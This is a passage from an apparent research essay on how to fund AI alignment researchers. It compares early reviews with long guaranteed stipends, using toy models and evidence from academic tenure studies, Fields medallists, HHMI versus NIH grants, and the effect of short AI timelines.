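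*Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa and colleagues, 2015) gives a formal argument for reviewing early and stopping often. A funder starts projects without knowing which could lead to a breakthrough. It can re-evaluate them later, when it knows more about their value, and abandon some to free money for new ones. Vilkkumaa and colleagues compare a funder that aims to maximise the total expected value of everything it funds with one that aims to maximise the number of exceptionally good projects.

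To get the most exceptional projects, a funder should start many and abandon a high proportion of them, but to get the most total value, it should pick fewer at the beginning and fund them for a long time. These aims conflict most when the funder's first judgments are very unreliable but become more accurate soon after a project starts.

Some evidence suggests that being able to drop projects is valuable, which is awkward for supporters of funding security, who usually recommend long grants as a way to get breakthroughs. *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024), a master's thesis, cites two relevant studies. A study of 1,500 German companies found that starting many projects was particularly useful under uncertainty, when the company could drop some later. A study of ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds energy research, found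 that the power to cut or end projects was most valuable when they performed poorly. Neither study concerned individual researchers living on stipends, and the thesis also cites work suggesting that funding that is too short or uncertain makes research more cautious.

Nintil makes a good objection to the model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers invent projects according to what they think will get funded. If they propose breakthrough projects only when they are confident of having plenty of time, a funder known for stopping projects early will never see those proposals. Tsvi described a similar problem in alignment, where few young people ask for three years to think about the field from scratch because there is no money or precedent for it, and funders conclude that few want to.

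Suppose a funder can pay for 60 person-years of research. One researcher in five is strong and produces 5 units of useful work a year, while the rest produce 1. The funder can't tell them apart in advance, so each funded year produces 1.8 units on average. If the funder guarantees 20 people three years each, it can expect 60 × 1.8 = 108 units.

The funder could instead pay 30 people for one year and renew the best 15 for two more, which also uses 60 person-years. The first year yields 54 units. If the review is perfect, the funder keeps all six strong researchers and nine others, who together produce 78 units over the next two years, for a total of 132. If the review is no better than chance, the 15 who stay produce 54 units over those two years, for a total of 108, the same as with the guarantee.

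On these figures, even a useless review does not reduce total output. But suppose the strong researchers respond to the threat of review by choosing safer work, worth s units a year instead of 5. With a perfect review, the total is then 18s + 42, which is less than the 108 produced without review if s is below about 3.7. A fall of a little over a quarter in the strong researchers' output would therefore cancel the benefit of perfect selection.

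The calculation assumes that they play safe for all three years, as they might if they faced another review after the third. If they played safe only in the first year, then returned to their best work, the total would be 6s + 102. The review would then do better than the guarantee unless their safe work was worth less than an ordinary researcher's output of 1 unit. A single early review followed by freedom is therefore much less harmful than a review every year.

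The table adds three complications. Two of the six strong researchers might refuse a one-year offer, leaving ordinary ones to take their places. The review might mistake all the strong researchers for ordinary ones. And a year of work might be worthless if the researcher has to abandon it.

| Policy | Total output | Output if abandoned work is worthless | Strong researchers who get three years |
|---|---|---|---|
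| Guarantee for 20 people | 108 | 108 | 4 |
| Perfect review | 132 | 117 | 6 |
| Review no better than chance | 108 | 81 | 3 |
| Perfect review, but strong researchers do safer work worth 3 units a year | 96 | 81 | 6 |
| Perfect review, but two strong researchers stay away | 108 | 93 | 4 |
| Review that drops every strong researcher | 84 | 45 | 0 |

If abandoned work is worthless, the review does better than the guarantee only if it identifies all six strong researchers, since keeping five would yield only 105 units. The time a review takes matters less, because a perfect review would still yield more than the guarantee unless it took more than about five months of each person's first year.

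A first-year review would probably work fairly well for experimentalists and badly for theorists. Kidd and his colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for *Talent needs in technical AI safety* and distinguished "iterators", who run experiments in quick succession, from "connectors", who link experiments to new theory. They thought iterators were easier to identify from their CVs and test results, and that connectors often need a long time to produce anything important. One reader objected that even an iterator can inflate a count of papers or code contributions, and Kidd's team largely agreed.

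Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, argued that the expert committees governments use to choose research projects are conservative and too often reject new ideas. However, a similar committee would probably also decide who gets guaranteed funding, and it might be even more cautious because it would choose fewer people and have no later chance to correct its mistakes.

Unconditional money also changes who applies. A would-be donor proposed in the LessWrong post *Alignment Fellowship* to pay about three people for two years each to work on whatever they liked, and suggested letting members of the Alignment Forum vote on the winners. One commenter replied that people would soon learn to win the vote, and that the money would attract newcomers interested only in promoting themselves. The donor admitted to being able only to "vibe-check" finalists. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone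 who had benefited from early-career support said there were now more grifters, and that earlier grants had so far produced little.

Low pay could discourage insincere applicants. A commenter under *Alignment Fellowship* suggested $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years as a minimal safety net, and thought such a low income would be a useful filter. It would also filter out sincere people with children or debts, which is the problem Carey wanted longer grants to solve.

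A funder can also get to know people before it commits. Nintil quotes advice from Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for more than 20 years. Weaver distrusted written references because the people who write them are too kind. He wanted his staff to visit candidates in their laboratories, build confidential relationships with many hard-headed scientists, and support only people they had no doubts about.

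Weaver's method would make guaranteed funding less risky, but it takes a lot of staff time and favours people whom insiders already know. It can also penalise traits that have little to do with research. To explain why character matters in choosing fellows, Weaver described a man who was probably the world's best expert on oak genetics but who didn't wash and swore so violently that most people wouldn't work with him. He had no students and no job. Yet a man like that might also gain more than anyone from an unconditional grant.

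### Guidance and feedback

Even if a funder chooses well, money may not be enough. Tsvi wanted to move a lot of funding from established alignment research to able newcomers who would work independently on the hardest problems. The funders interviewed for *Talent needs in technical AI safety* wanted nearly the reverse. They said they had plenty of talented applicants but would prefer more proposals in a few existing directions to many speculative new ones.

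Kidd was sympathetic to Tsvi's aim and had a budget to give away through Manifund, a platform where donors let other people choose grants. But he doubted that no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years were the right way to help young researchers. They might also need mentors, ways to find out whether their ideas work, and access to the most advanced AI models. A theorist can manage without that access, but someone studying how large models behave may get little done on a stipend that covers only living costs.

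AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) offers much of what Kidd thought was missing. Fellows get $12,000 for eight weeks (equivalent to $78,000 a year), computing power, and a research manager who works with their team every day. AE Studio's alignment team also sets the research direction, and every team works towards a LessWrong post. But the funding is short-term, and fellows cannot choose their own research problems.

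Mentors can also narrow what people are willing to try. Tsvi thought an exploratory PhD could only work for people who didn't care about the opinions of those around them, especially the person funding and advising them. Kidd, who favoured such PhDs, thought guaranteed funding would ease the pressure, and that students could work alongside other alignment researchers in shared offices in Berkeley, Boston and London.

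Kidd also offered to consider funding a new version of Refine, a three-month programme that had helped people start their own theoretical research. A participant liked the idea but said such work takes about ten times as long to get going. Another agreed that three months was too short, but pointed out that a much longer programme would demand a lot from its organisers, who would have to avoid making participants less productive than they would have been on their own.

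This disagreement is partly about who gives the feedback. A mentor with no control over funding can still give the prompt feedback required in Manso's model, while funders' decisions often include very little. One applicant to a fund for effective altruism projects complained that his rejection email contained nothing except "no". But researchers can ignore a mentor who has no power over them, and those who most need correcting may be the most likely to do so. That is a reason to keep some form of review for beginners, but a weaker reason to review people who have already shown that they seek out criticism.

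### Short timelines

Many people in AI doubt the premise of academic tenure that a question worth asking now will still be worth asking in twenty years. Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant, argued in 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive within the next few years. It also said that the best AI systems could already make nontrivial progress in theoretical research, and that this made it the right time to automate alignment work.

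Resolution is an interested party, since it raised its money to do this work, and nontrivial progress on some theoretical problems is far from a researcher's whole job. But if Resolution is even partly right, a ten-year stipend that starts in 2026 could outlast its purpose by many years. Money for computing might also become more useful than money for salaries. Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI models for semi-automated reasoning and on chips for its experiments, and a funder that has promised its whole budget to individuals could not pay for either.

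Suppose that each year after the first, AI has a 15% chance of making a researcher's line of work obsolete. A three-year grant then buys about 2.6 useful years on average, or 86% of what the funder pays for. A ten-year grant buys about 5.4 useful years, or 54%.

Short timelines also weaken the argument for exploration. In the earlier example based on Manso's model, a new approach was worth trying only with more than three secure years. With the same 15% annual chance of obsolescence, the new approach needs four years of funding to do better, and with a 25% chance it needs five. If the chance is one in three or higher, no length of funding makes the new approach worthwhile, unless a success with it is worth more than a success with a familiar one. A chance that high means the work is more likely than not to become pointless in the two years after the first year.

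These figures are based on the assumption that researchers stay with one line of work, which an unconditional grant does not require. Researchers who choose their own questions can drop one as soon as an AI system answers it. Under a project grant, they may have to finish the agreed plan or ask permission to change it. Short timelines are therefore a stronger reason to avoid long commitments to projects than long commitments to people, though a person's skills can become obsolete too.

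Funders also can't always make up for lost time by hiring more people later. In a LessWrong exchange involving Kidd, one participant distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research that must be done in sequence. If the second kind is the bottleneck, the field should give up some growth to attract people who are good at long chains of thought. On that view, three people with one year each are a poor substitute for one person with three years, and a close deadline is a reason to start such people early and leave them alone.

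Those who favour theory also fear that urgency will push everyone towards whatever produces results soonest. In the discussion of *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, Tsvi compared most current alignment work to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. This work is easier to do and check than theory, and better funded, but in Tsvi's view it avoids the hardest parts of the problem. If those parts decide whether alignment succeeds, many quick results on other parts won't help.

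One opponent compared this confidence to planning the hard part of a climb before reaching base camp, when the parts that look hardest from a distance may turn out to be easy. This seems like a good argument against committing anyone to a particular deep question for ten years, but it doesn't show that nobody should get ten years of funding. Tsvi doubted that any existing alignment research was promising, and was arguing about how best to fund the work if people were going to try.

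The money at stake also depends on when powerful AI arrives. A funder that promises a stipend until 2036 may have to set aside the later years' money at the start. If AI then solves the alignment problem or causes a catastrophe in 2029, the remaining payments will matter little, but the funder will have been unable to use that money in 2027 or 2028, when it might have helped most.

### Duties to donors and other applicants

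Rich donors can give their own money to whomever they like, but funders such as UK AISI and the Long-Term Future Fund have been spending other people's money. The fund's donors could have given to charities with measurable results, such as malaria net distributors. Donors need a great deal of trust in a fund that doesn't ask its grantees for results.

Some donors want to know more about how grants are decided. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a donor who described his gifts as tiny asked how many of the fund's decisions involved even a rough calculation of the benefits. The fund manager who replied did not have a good sense of the number, because each manager decided whether to do such a calculation.

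A funder can still explain how it chooses people. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) contained very detailed reports on many of its grants, and the fund encouraged people who wanted less publicity to apply anyway. In *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), the fund's departing chair drew attention to its eligibility criteria at its lawyers' request. Neither form of openness requires grantees to produce results by a deadline. But explaining clearly why someone seemed promising in 2021 does not show that the money did any good.

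Long guarantees can also be unfair to other applicants. In a small field, the people who assess applications often know the applicants as colleagues or friends. In answer to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described a shared spreadsheet in which each manager voted and suggested an amount, and said that the fund was still working out better policies. If a manager favours a friend with a six-month grant, another manager may question it at renewal, but a ten-year guarantee could extend the same favour over a large share of a career.

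Guarantees also mean that fewer people get funded. In the example with 60 person-years, ten people who would have had a year to prove themselves under the review scheme get no funding. This matters most to applicants without famous supervisors or friends among the grantmakers, because they can show their ability only by doing the work. But half of the 30 people in the review scheme lose their income after a year, and those who moved country or left a secure job for the chance may also feel unfairly treated.

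Regular reviews don't necessarily protect donors from disappointment. Parkkali modelled a funder that has to show results. It tries to get as many breakthroughs as possible in the long run, but must also have a high enough probability of reaching a target for total value in the short run. Being able to stop weak projects could make the funder more likely to meet that target when projects were large, but not when they were small. Funding more small projects conditionally, or for longer before the review, led to riskier policies. Parkkali attributed this partly to the rigidity of the model, in which the funder has to follow the same policy in every period. Grants to individual alignment researchers are small projects, so a funder that reviews them every year may be giving its donors less protection than they think.

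## What happens to research after academic tenure?

The 500 top-ranked colleges and universities in the United States all have some kind of tenure, according to *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018). Tenure therefore provides a lot of evidence about what researchers do with lasting security, though they get it only after passing a long evaluation.

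### Why universities grant tenure

In 1940 an American association of professors and one of colleges agreed on a statement that tenure should protect the freedom to teach and do research, and should make the profession secure enough to attract able people. Economists have asked the narrower question of why an employer would agree to grant tenure.

*Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) explains tenure by its effect on hiring rather than on exploration. Professors choose their own colleagues because they can judge a specialist's work better than administrators can. If a university dismissed the weakest member of each department every few years, the weakest members would vote for bad candidates to protect their own jobs. Tenure removes that motive. *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls this the most persuasive argument for tenure,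 which on this view is a necessary evil.

Carmichael thought his model also fitted the way universities sometimes close whole departments in a budget crisis. If they dismissed the weakest individuals instead, professors everywhere would again have a reason to avoid hiring strong colleagues.

This argument for tenure applies when alignment researchers assess each other's applications to the same small pool of money, because a researcher whose own funding is safe can praise a rival without putting that funding at risk. It doesn't apply to a donor who picks grantees without the researchers' help.

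Another theory is that tenure compensates risk-averse professors for doing risky research. Cater, Lew and Pivato (2017), in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, object that other employers also hire risk-averse people for uncertain work, without promising to forgive very poor performance of a core duty. They also ask why universities have been moving away from tenure-eligible staff if tenure benefits universities in some unique way.

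Tenure may also be a screening test. If the probation is hard enough, the people who pass will be those who work hard whatever their incentives, so the university can safely stop monitoring them and their output should stay high after tenure. If moral hazard matters more, output should fall. If security encourages exploration, as Manso's model predicts, professors should produce more unusual work and more failures.

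### How much professors publish

The largest study of these predictions is *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, by Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024). They searched records of about 314,000 faculty at American universities that award PhDs for people who moved from assistant to associate professor, which is usually when tenure comes. Their main sample has 12,611 people in 15 disciplines who were promoted between 2012 and 2015. The sample excludes the humanities, where books often matter more than articles, and particle physics, where author lists are unusually long.

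One study counted each academic's papers for five years before tenure and five years after. On average, output rose steeply during probation, peaked in the year before tenure and then stayed close to that peak. The pattern was the same at higher- and lower-ranked universities. The rise also stopped at tenure whether people got it six years after their PhD or fourteen, so ageing is unlikely to explain why output levelled off.

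Output after tenure differed greatly between disciplines. It fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, and remained steady in the other ten, including biology, chemistry and physics. Those ten mostly organise research in laboratories, where a professor leads students and postdoctoral researchers and pays for them with grants.

Very few professors stopped publishing altogether, and far more doubled their output. In the laboratory disciplines most published more per year after tenure than before, while in the other five disciplines most published less. This comparison makes tenure look better than it should, however, because it uses the average of the five years before tenure, when output was still rising. Someone who published 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 papers in those years and then 4 a year would count as having increased their output from 3 to 4, even though they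 had slowed down from their peak of 5.

Still, almost none of these professors stopped working in the first five years after tenure. That is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of moral hazard, in which people stop working once they can't lose their jobs.

Individual careers vary much more than such averages suggest. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,453 computer scientists across all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. Their average output followed the familiar pattern, rising for about five years after hiring, declining slowly for another five and then levelling off.

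Way and colleagues tested how many professors followed the usual rise and decline by fitting two connected straight lines to the yearly paper counts of each of the 1,091 professors with careers of 10 to 25 years. For two thirds of these professors, a single straight line fit at least as well after adjusting for the extra complexity of two. The researchers concluded that only about a fifth of faculty clearly showed the usual pattern. The other records took many different shapes, and even professors who followed the usual pattern had large swings from year to year.

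The data covered only people who still had faculty jobs in 2011–12, and Way and colleagues aligned careers by hiring date, so they could have missed a sudden change in output at tenure. Their result still gives funders a reason not to assume that a researcher whose output drops after receiving a long grant is slacking, since many professors' output drops at some point for no reason an outsider could identify.

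### Hits, topics and novelty

Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the top 5% most cited in its subfield and year. After tenure, the share of papers that were hits fell across the disciplines, and the number of hits per person generally fell too. In the laboratory disciplines, then, professors published as much as before but wrote fewer highly cited papers.

They also asked when each professor's most cited paper appeared. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the citation scores among each person's own papers 100 times. The top paper came before tenure more often than in the shuffled careers. Among researchers outside the tenure system, it could come at any point in their sequence of papers. The result was the same when they counted only papers with the professor as last author, usually the senior position, so help from former supervisors does not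 explain it.

To find out whether professors changed subject after tenure, Tripodi and colleagues linked any two of a professor's papers that cited some of the same work, and used an algorithm to group closely linked papers into topics. This method needs a reasonable number of papers, so they included only the 8,963 professors with at least five papers both before and after tenure. About two thirds of them started at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Nearly everyone kept at least one old topic.

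The two-thirds figure has no obvious baseline, so it may not reflect a burst of exploration after tenure. Many researchers who never came up for tenure would also start something new in any five-year period.

Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty using the pairs of journals in each paper's references. They called a paper novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than a randomised citation network would produce. Novelty rose after tenure by this measure and by a second one that compares each paper only with others from the same subfield and year.

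The increase in novelty was small. A paper published after tenure was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than the same person's pre-tenure papers, controlling for subfield, or about 0.7 points controlling for journal instead. Unlike the publication rate, the novelty rate had no obvious break at tenure, so the increase could be a gradual effect of experience. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) reported that professors almost always published their most novel paper after tenure, but Tripodi and colleagues found only that they tended to.

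Tripodi and colleagues' most useful result for judging exploration concerns about 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure and also kept an old one. Their papers on the old topic had the highest hit rate before tenure, but afterwards it fell well below the rate for papers on the new topic. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the old topics were running out of good ideas. Professors may also have kept topics that had just gone unusually well, and whose hit rates then returned to normal. The results for new topics are biased too, since a topic that failed before producing any papers would not appear in the data.

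### Did tenure cause these changes?

Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors in their main sample with four other groups. The first had earned PhDs in the same year and subfield but had not received tenure by the end of the period. The second had moved to Britain, Germany or France after an American PhD, and the third worked for American government bodies such as national laboratories. The fourth held posts that could not lead to tenure at two large universities. Output changed smoothly in all four groups, without the sharp break that the main sample showed at tenure.

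This makes it likely that something about tenure matters, but it doesn't show what. Promotion removes a deadline, makes the job secure and often brings more committee work. People who enter the tenure track also differ from those who go to a national laboratory. Assigning tenure at random would settle the question, but no university seems likely to do that.

For these reasons, Tripodi and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. Tripodi went further in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, saying the results show that tenure "allows scientists to take more risks". The results are consistent with that claim, but a gradual rise in novelty of about a percentage point is weak evidence for it.

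Part of the fall in hits could come from selection. Suppose every assistant professor in a department is equally good and averages one hit every five years, purely by luck. The university gives tenure to those with at least one hit in their first five years. About 63% qualify, and they have averaged 1.58 hits each. In the next five years they average one each, a fall of 37%, although nobody has changed their effort, ability or choice of subject.

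### Economists over ten years

A five-year follow-up is too short to show whether the decline continues. Brogaard and colleagues followed 980 economists and finance professors for ten years after tenure. All had worked in one of the top 50 American departments and received tenure before 2004. The study counted papers in 51 leading journals and divided credit among co-authors. A "home run" was a paper in the top 10% by citations for its year, a looser standard than the top 5%, and a "bomb" was one in the bottom 10%.

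| | First two years after tenure | Next eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | down about 30% | down a further 15% |
| Home runs per year | down about 30% | down a further 35% |

Ten years after tenure, economists published about 40% fewer papers a year than in the tenure year, and about 55% fewer home runs. The chance that a paper was a home run fell from 20% to 15%. Bombs became 35% more common between the second year after tenure and the tenth.

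Brogaard and colleagues think the first drop is largely an effect of timing, because universities grant tenure just after a run of success and candidates try to get papers out before the deadline. Neither of these should still be reducing the number of hits eight years later, so the slower decline afterwards needs another explanation.

Brogaard and colleagues considered several explanations for the decline after tenure. Output peaked around tenure whether people got it in their fifth, sixth or seventh year, so time since the PhD could not fully explain the pattern. Extra administrative work should have made people drop their weakest projects first, which would have raised the share of home runs. In an earlier draft of the study, the decline from the second year to the tenth was the same for people who began at ten elite universities, and for people tenured by 1994, whose papers had had at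 least ten years to collect citations.

The draft also found that, after allowing for differences between individuals, economists were no more likely after tenure than before to work with a new co-author, publish in a new journal or enter a new area such as labour economics. This finding and the larger study's, that two thirds of professors started new topics, can both be true, because an economist can take up a new question without leaving labour economics. The draft's comparison with the years before tenure also suggests that some of those new topics would have appeared without tenure.

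Brogaard and colleagues concluded that economists take fewer risks after tenure, since more risk should produce more highly cited papers as well as more rarely cited ones. Some of the behaviour they mention, such as promoting papers less at conferences, looks more like reduced effort than reduced risk. They did not conclude that universities should abolish tenure. Tenure may let universities pay less, and the hope of getting it may make people work harder beforehand.

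Earlier studies were smaller and gave mixed results. According to the draft, Holley found in 1977 that a group of 97 sociologists published less after tenure and that their work was worse. Li and Ou-Yang found no statistically significant change in the impact of economists and finance professors at 25 leading schools, and Yoon found a slight decline among law professors.

### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

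Comparisons of researchers before and after tenure lack a group of equally good researchers who did not get it. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) found something close to such a group by studying the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Every four years, a committee awards it to two to four people who are under 40 or close to it. The prize money is only about $15,000, but winners can expect job offers, research funding and a reputation that one odd project will not damage.

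Luck plays a large part in who wins the Fields Medal. Oded Schramm, who would almost certainly have won in 2002, was born three weeks too early to qualify. Harish-Chandra lost his chance in 1958 because a committee member wrongly thought he belonged to the same school of mathematics as another winner. Borjas and Doran therefore compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major prizes and whose early work was highly cited.

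Both groups published three to four papers a year until the medal was decided. Afterwards the medallists published about 1.4 fewer a year than expected from the comparison group, or about 24% fewer when Borjas and Doran measured the change in percentage terms. They were 15.6 percentage points less likely to have a year in the top 0.5% of mathematicians by citations per paper. Their chance of publishing work that nobody cited rose by 5.3 percentage points. They also took on slightly fewer students.

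The medallists' research topics changed even more. Borjas and Doran used 73 categories of mathematics and marked a paper as distant if it fell outside a person's two main early fields and the 15 fields closest to each. Before the medal, about 5% of papers in both groups were distant. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

Moving to a distant field added about 0.2 years to the time a paper took. The medal raised the chance of such a move by about 15 percentage points, which at four papers a year means 0.6 more papers a year in distant fields. The extra time is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years of work per year, so exploration explains about half of the 24% fall. This calculation is rough, and the other half could be due to leisure, travel or the demands on a famous person's time.

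Some of these moves led to valuable work. After winning his medal for work in topology, Stephen Smale studied oscillators, such as pendulums and springs. A young physicist he told about this thought the subject absurdly elementary, but Smale's work helped build the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. René Thom and David Mumford also took up applied subjects far from their prize-winning work. Citation counts may undervalue such moves, because the database covered a limited set of mainly mathematical journals and could miss citations in biology or economics.

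Winning a Fields Medal differs from getting tenure, and most winners probably had secure jobs already. Still, mathematics needs little equipment, so the study comes close to showing what very able people do when they no longer have to prove themselves. The medallists explored more and produced fewer very successful papers. But few alignment researchers have a Fields medallist's record, and people with weaker records might use the same freedom less well.

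### Less effort, more risk or a push before tenure

Three explanations for the fall in hits have different implications for funders. Professors may put less effort into research after tenure. They may take more risks and so fail more often. Or the years before tenure may have been exceptional, because people worked harder to meet the deadline and universities promoted those who had recently been lucky.

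| Explanation | What should happen to papers and hits | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Both fall, and keep falling if motivation fades | Hours spent on research before and after tenure |
| More risk | Fewer papers, more failures, and a larger share of hits among the papers that succeed | Records of abandoned projects and unpublished results |
| A push or luck before tenure | Both drop soon after tenure, then level off | Records of people who faced the deadline and narrowly missed tenure, or who got security without a probation |

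More risk cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the quality of a professor's papers follows a bell curve and 5% of them are hits. If she takes more risks and the spread widens by 20% around the same average, the share of hits rises to about 8.5%. For the share to fall below 5%, her average paper must also get worse, by more than about a third of the original standard deviation. That could happen if she moves into a subject she knows less well, as many of the medallists did.

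Defenders of tenure can reply that failed projects often go unpublished. This plausibly explains the fall in economists' output, but it explains the fall in the share of home runs less well, since the risky projects that did reach a leading journal should have been the successful ones. The economists' boldest work might have appeared outside the 51 journals, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

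The tenure deadline clearly affects professors' research. Tripodi and colleagues found that differences in output between professors shrank as tenure approached, were smallest in the year before it and then grew again. We would expect this pattern if a common standard pushed people with different habits towards the same level. It also fits the unusually early timing of the professors' most cited papers.

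I tentatively read the three studies as showing that a push before tenure, together with luck, probably explains much of the first drop. The economists' long decline looks more like reduced effort or ambition, and exploration explains part of the drop among the mathematicians. The economists may have put less effort into research because tenured professors often take on more committee work, advising and administration, but none of these studies recorded how people spent their hours. An alignment researcher on an unconditional grant would have few such duties, so a funder may see a smaller decline than the economists'.

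The best test would come from universities that weakened tenure for professors who already had it, because those professors had passed the same review as their colleagues elsewhere and then lost some of their security. If they began producing more hit papers, reduced effort would seem a more likely explanation for the usual decline in hits after tenure. If they also worked more on familiar topics, tenure must have been supporting exploration.

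Because the push to win tenure matters, the whole drop after tenure can't be attributed to security. Nor does the steady output of tenured biologists show that security is harmless, since they first spent years competing for it. A funder that gave a newcomer ten unconditional years would get neither the push nor the screening.

### Tenured professors who still need grants

Tenure secures a professor's salary but rarely pays for a laboratory, so a tenured biologist still depends on funders in a way a mathematician does not. Tripodi and colleagues found that professors in laboratory disciplines were generally more likely to win a grant after tenure. Mathematics was an exception among the other five disciplines because individual grants are common there.

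After tenure, output held steady in the disciplines where professors still had to compete for money, and mostly fell in those where they could work without it. One explanation is that the need for grants keeps people productive. Another is that a laboratory's students and postdoctoral researchers keep writing papers whatever the professor does. In Physics World, Tripodi mentioned both teams and sustained funding as possible reasons. Output also held steady when he and his colleagues counted only papers with the professor as last author, but this does not rule out the second explanation, since the head of a laboratory is often listed last on work that others did.

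However, the hit rate fell in the laboratory disciplines too, so competition for grants did not keep it up. If the need for funding does maintain output, it seems to maintain the number of papers better than the number of important ones. These professors also don't show what researchers with secure funding would do in a field with expensive equipment, because their salaries are safe but they must still propose work that a funder will accept.

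## Do long, flexible grants produce better science?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, pays the salaries and part of the research costs of a few hundred biomedical scientists for years at a time, without tying them to a project. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared these scientists with others who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. They estimated that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled the number of top papers a scientist wrote. Advocates of funding researchers instead of projects often cite that figure.

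### HHMI appointments and NIH grants

The R01, the NIH's standard grant for a single project, differs from an HHMI appointment in almost every aspect of funding security.

| | HHMI appointment | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years in the 1990s, now seven | Now about five years |
| Application | A record of past work and a broad plan | A specific project, described at much greater length |
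| Review | Interviews with the leading candidates | A committee that applicants never meet |
| Renewal | Over 80% succeed | Roughly 30% succeed |
| Notice | Two further years of funding after a refusal | The end date |

The chance of renewal matters more here than the length of each term. If renewal rates stayed constant, 64% of HHMI investigators would win two renewals in a row, compared with 9% of R01 holders. The median HHMI investigator keeps the appointment for about 16 years. But comparing renewal rates exaggerates how insecure NIH scientists are, because many hold several grants and can survive losing one.

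An HHMI appointment still has conditions. Investigators must spend three quarters of their time on research, and many also apply for NIH grants because HHMI doesn't cover all their staff. Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was fairly lax, and that reviewers mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain prospects. The second review depended much more on results. This is close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards late success, so HHMI is a better test of that contract than of funding without review.

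### What happened after appointment

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

They made two adjustments. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from characteristics such as career age, gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and high-impact papers written since leaving their mentors. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees. Second, they compared how much each group changed after the appointments, so only a widening gap between the groups would count as an effect. If HHMI scientists had published twice as many top papers as the others both before and after the appointments, the comparison would show no effect.

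By the study's preferred estimates, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the same scientist's least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

HHMI investigators' papers also had newer keywords than the comparison group's, and their keywords changed more after appointment. A wider range of journals cited their work. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the programme had led the investigators to explore new topics.

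HHMI investigators published 39% more papers in total and an estimated 35% more flops, so the chance that any one paper would flop barely changed. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 41%, which is a good result for HHMI. "Incentives and Creativity" treats the increase in flops as especially good evidence of risk-taking, because a funder that merely picked brilliant people should see fewer failures. But once the increase in total papers is taken into account, the pattern looks less like people taking bigger gambles than the separate totals suggest.

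### Were the HHMI scientists better to begin with?

José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, thinks the headline figure may be too good to be true. His main concern is that HHMI chose exceptional people. Even before their appointments, they had more than twice as many top papers as the comparison group. These are the unadjusted ratios between the two groups' averages:

| HHMI scientists compared with the others | Before appointment | Whole career |
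|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| Papers in the top 5% | 1.76 times | 2.05 times |
| Papers in the top 1% | 2.28 times | 2.65 times |
| NIH funding | 1.35 times | 0.82 times |

The gap in top-1% papers widened by only 16%. This figure understates the change after appointment, because it uses career totals, which include earlier papers. If the comparison group at least doubled its number of top papers over the rest of its members' careers, the ratio between the groups for later papers alone was at most about 3.0, so the gap widened by no more than a third.

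The adjustments produce an estimate of 96%, while a simpler comparison of changes gave 43%. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that the method behind the larger estimate is vulnerable to bias if the two groups were already on different paths. Ricón also points out that HHMI scientists were already publishing more top papers before their appointment, while the comparison group later published fewer. He finds the increase in total papers more believable because it shows up more clearly after the appointments.

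The decline in the comparison group could come from luck. Suppose that HHMI appointees and a matched set of prize winners had all been publishing two top papers a year. Suppose also that HHMI's interviewers had picked people who normally publish two, while the prize winners normally publish one and had been lucky. The prize winners would then fall back to one a year and the appointees would stay at two. The appointment would seem to have doubled the appointees' output of top papers, even though it had no effect.

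This explanation works only if HHMI's selectors knew something about the candidates that the publication records don't show. That is plausible, because the selectors could read the papers and meet the candidates, and the statistical model that predicted appointments couldn't use what they learned. The model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed.

Azoulay and colleagues gave three replies. Before the appointments, the two groups had worked on equally new topics, and an equally wide range of journals had cited them, so HHMI did not seem to have picked people who were already exploring. Similar people sat on the prize committees and HHMI's panels, so they were unlikely to be much better at spotting explorers for one than for the other. Scientists who wanted freedom also could not apply on their own, because universities nominated the candidates and each had very few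 places. Ricón answers that universities would have known what HHMI liked and nominated people accordingly.

He also objects to how the paper describes the alternative, the R01 grant. *Incentives and Creativity* gives the typical R01 as three years long, based on grants from 1960 to 2002, but fewer than a tenth of R01s were that short by the time it was published. This doesn't affect the measured difference between the groups, but it means a funder can't use the study to work out what happens when longer grants replace three-year ones.

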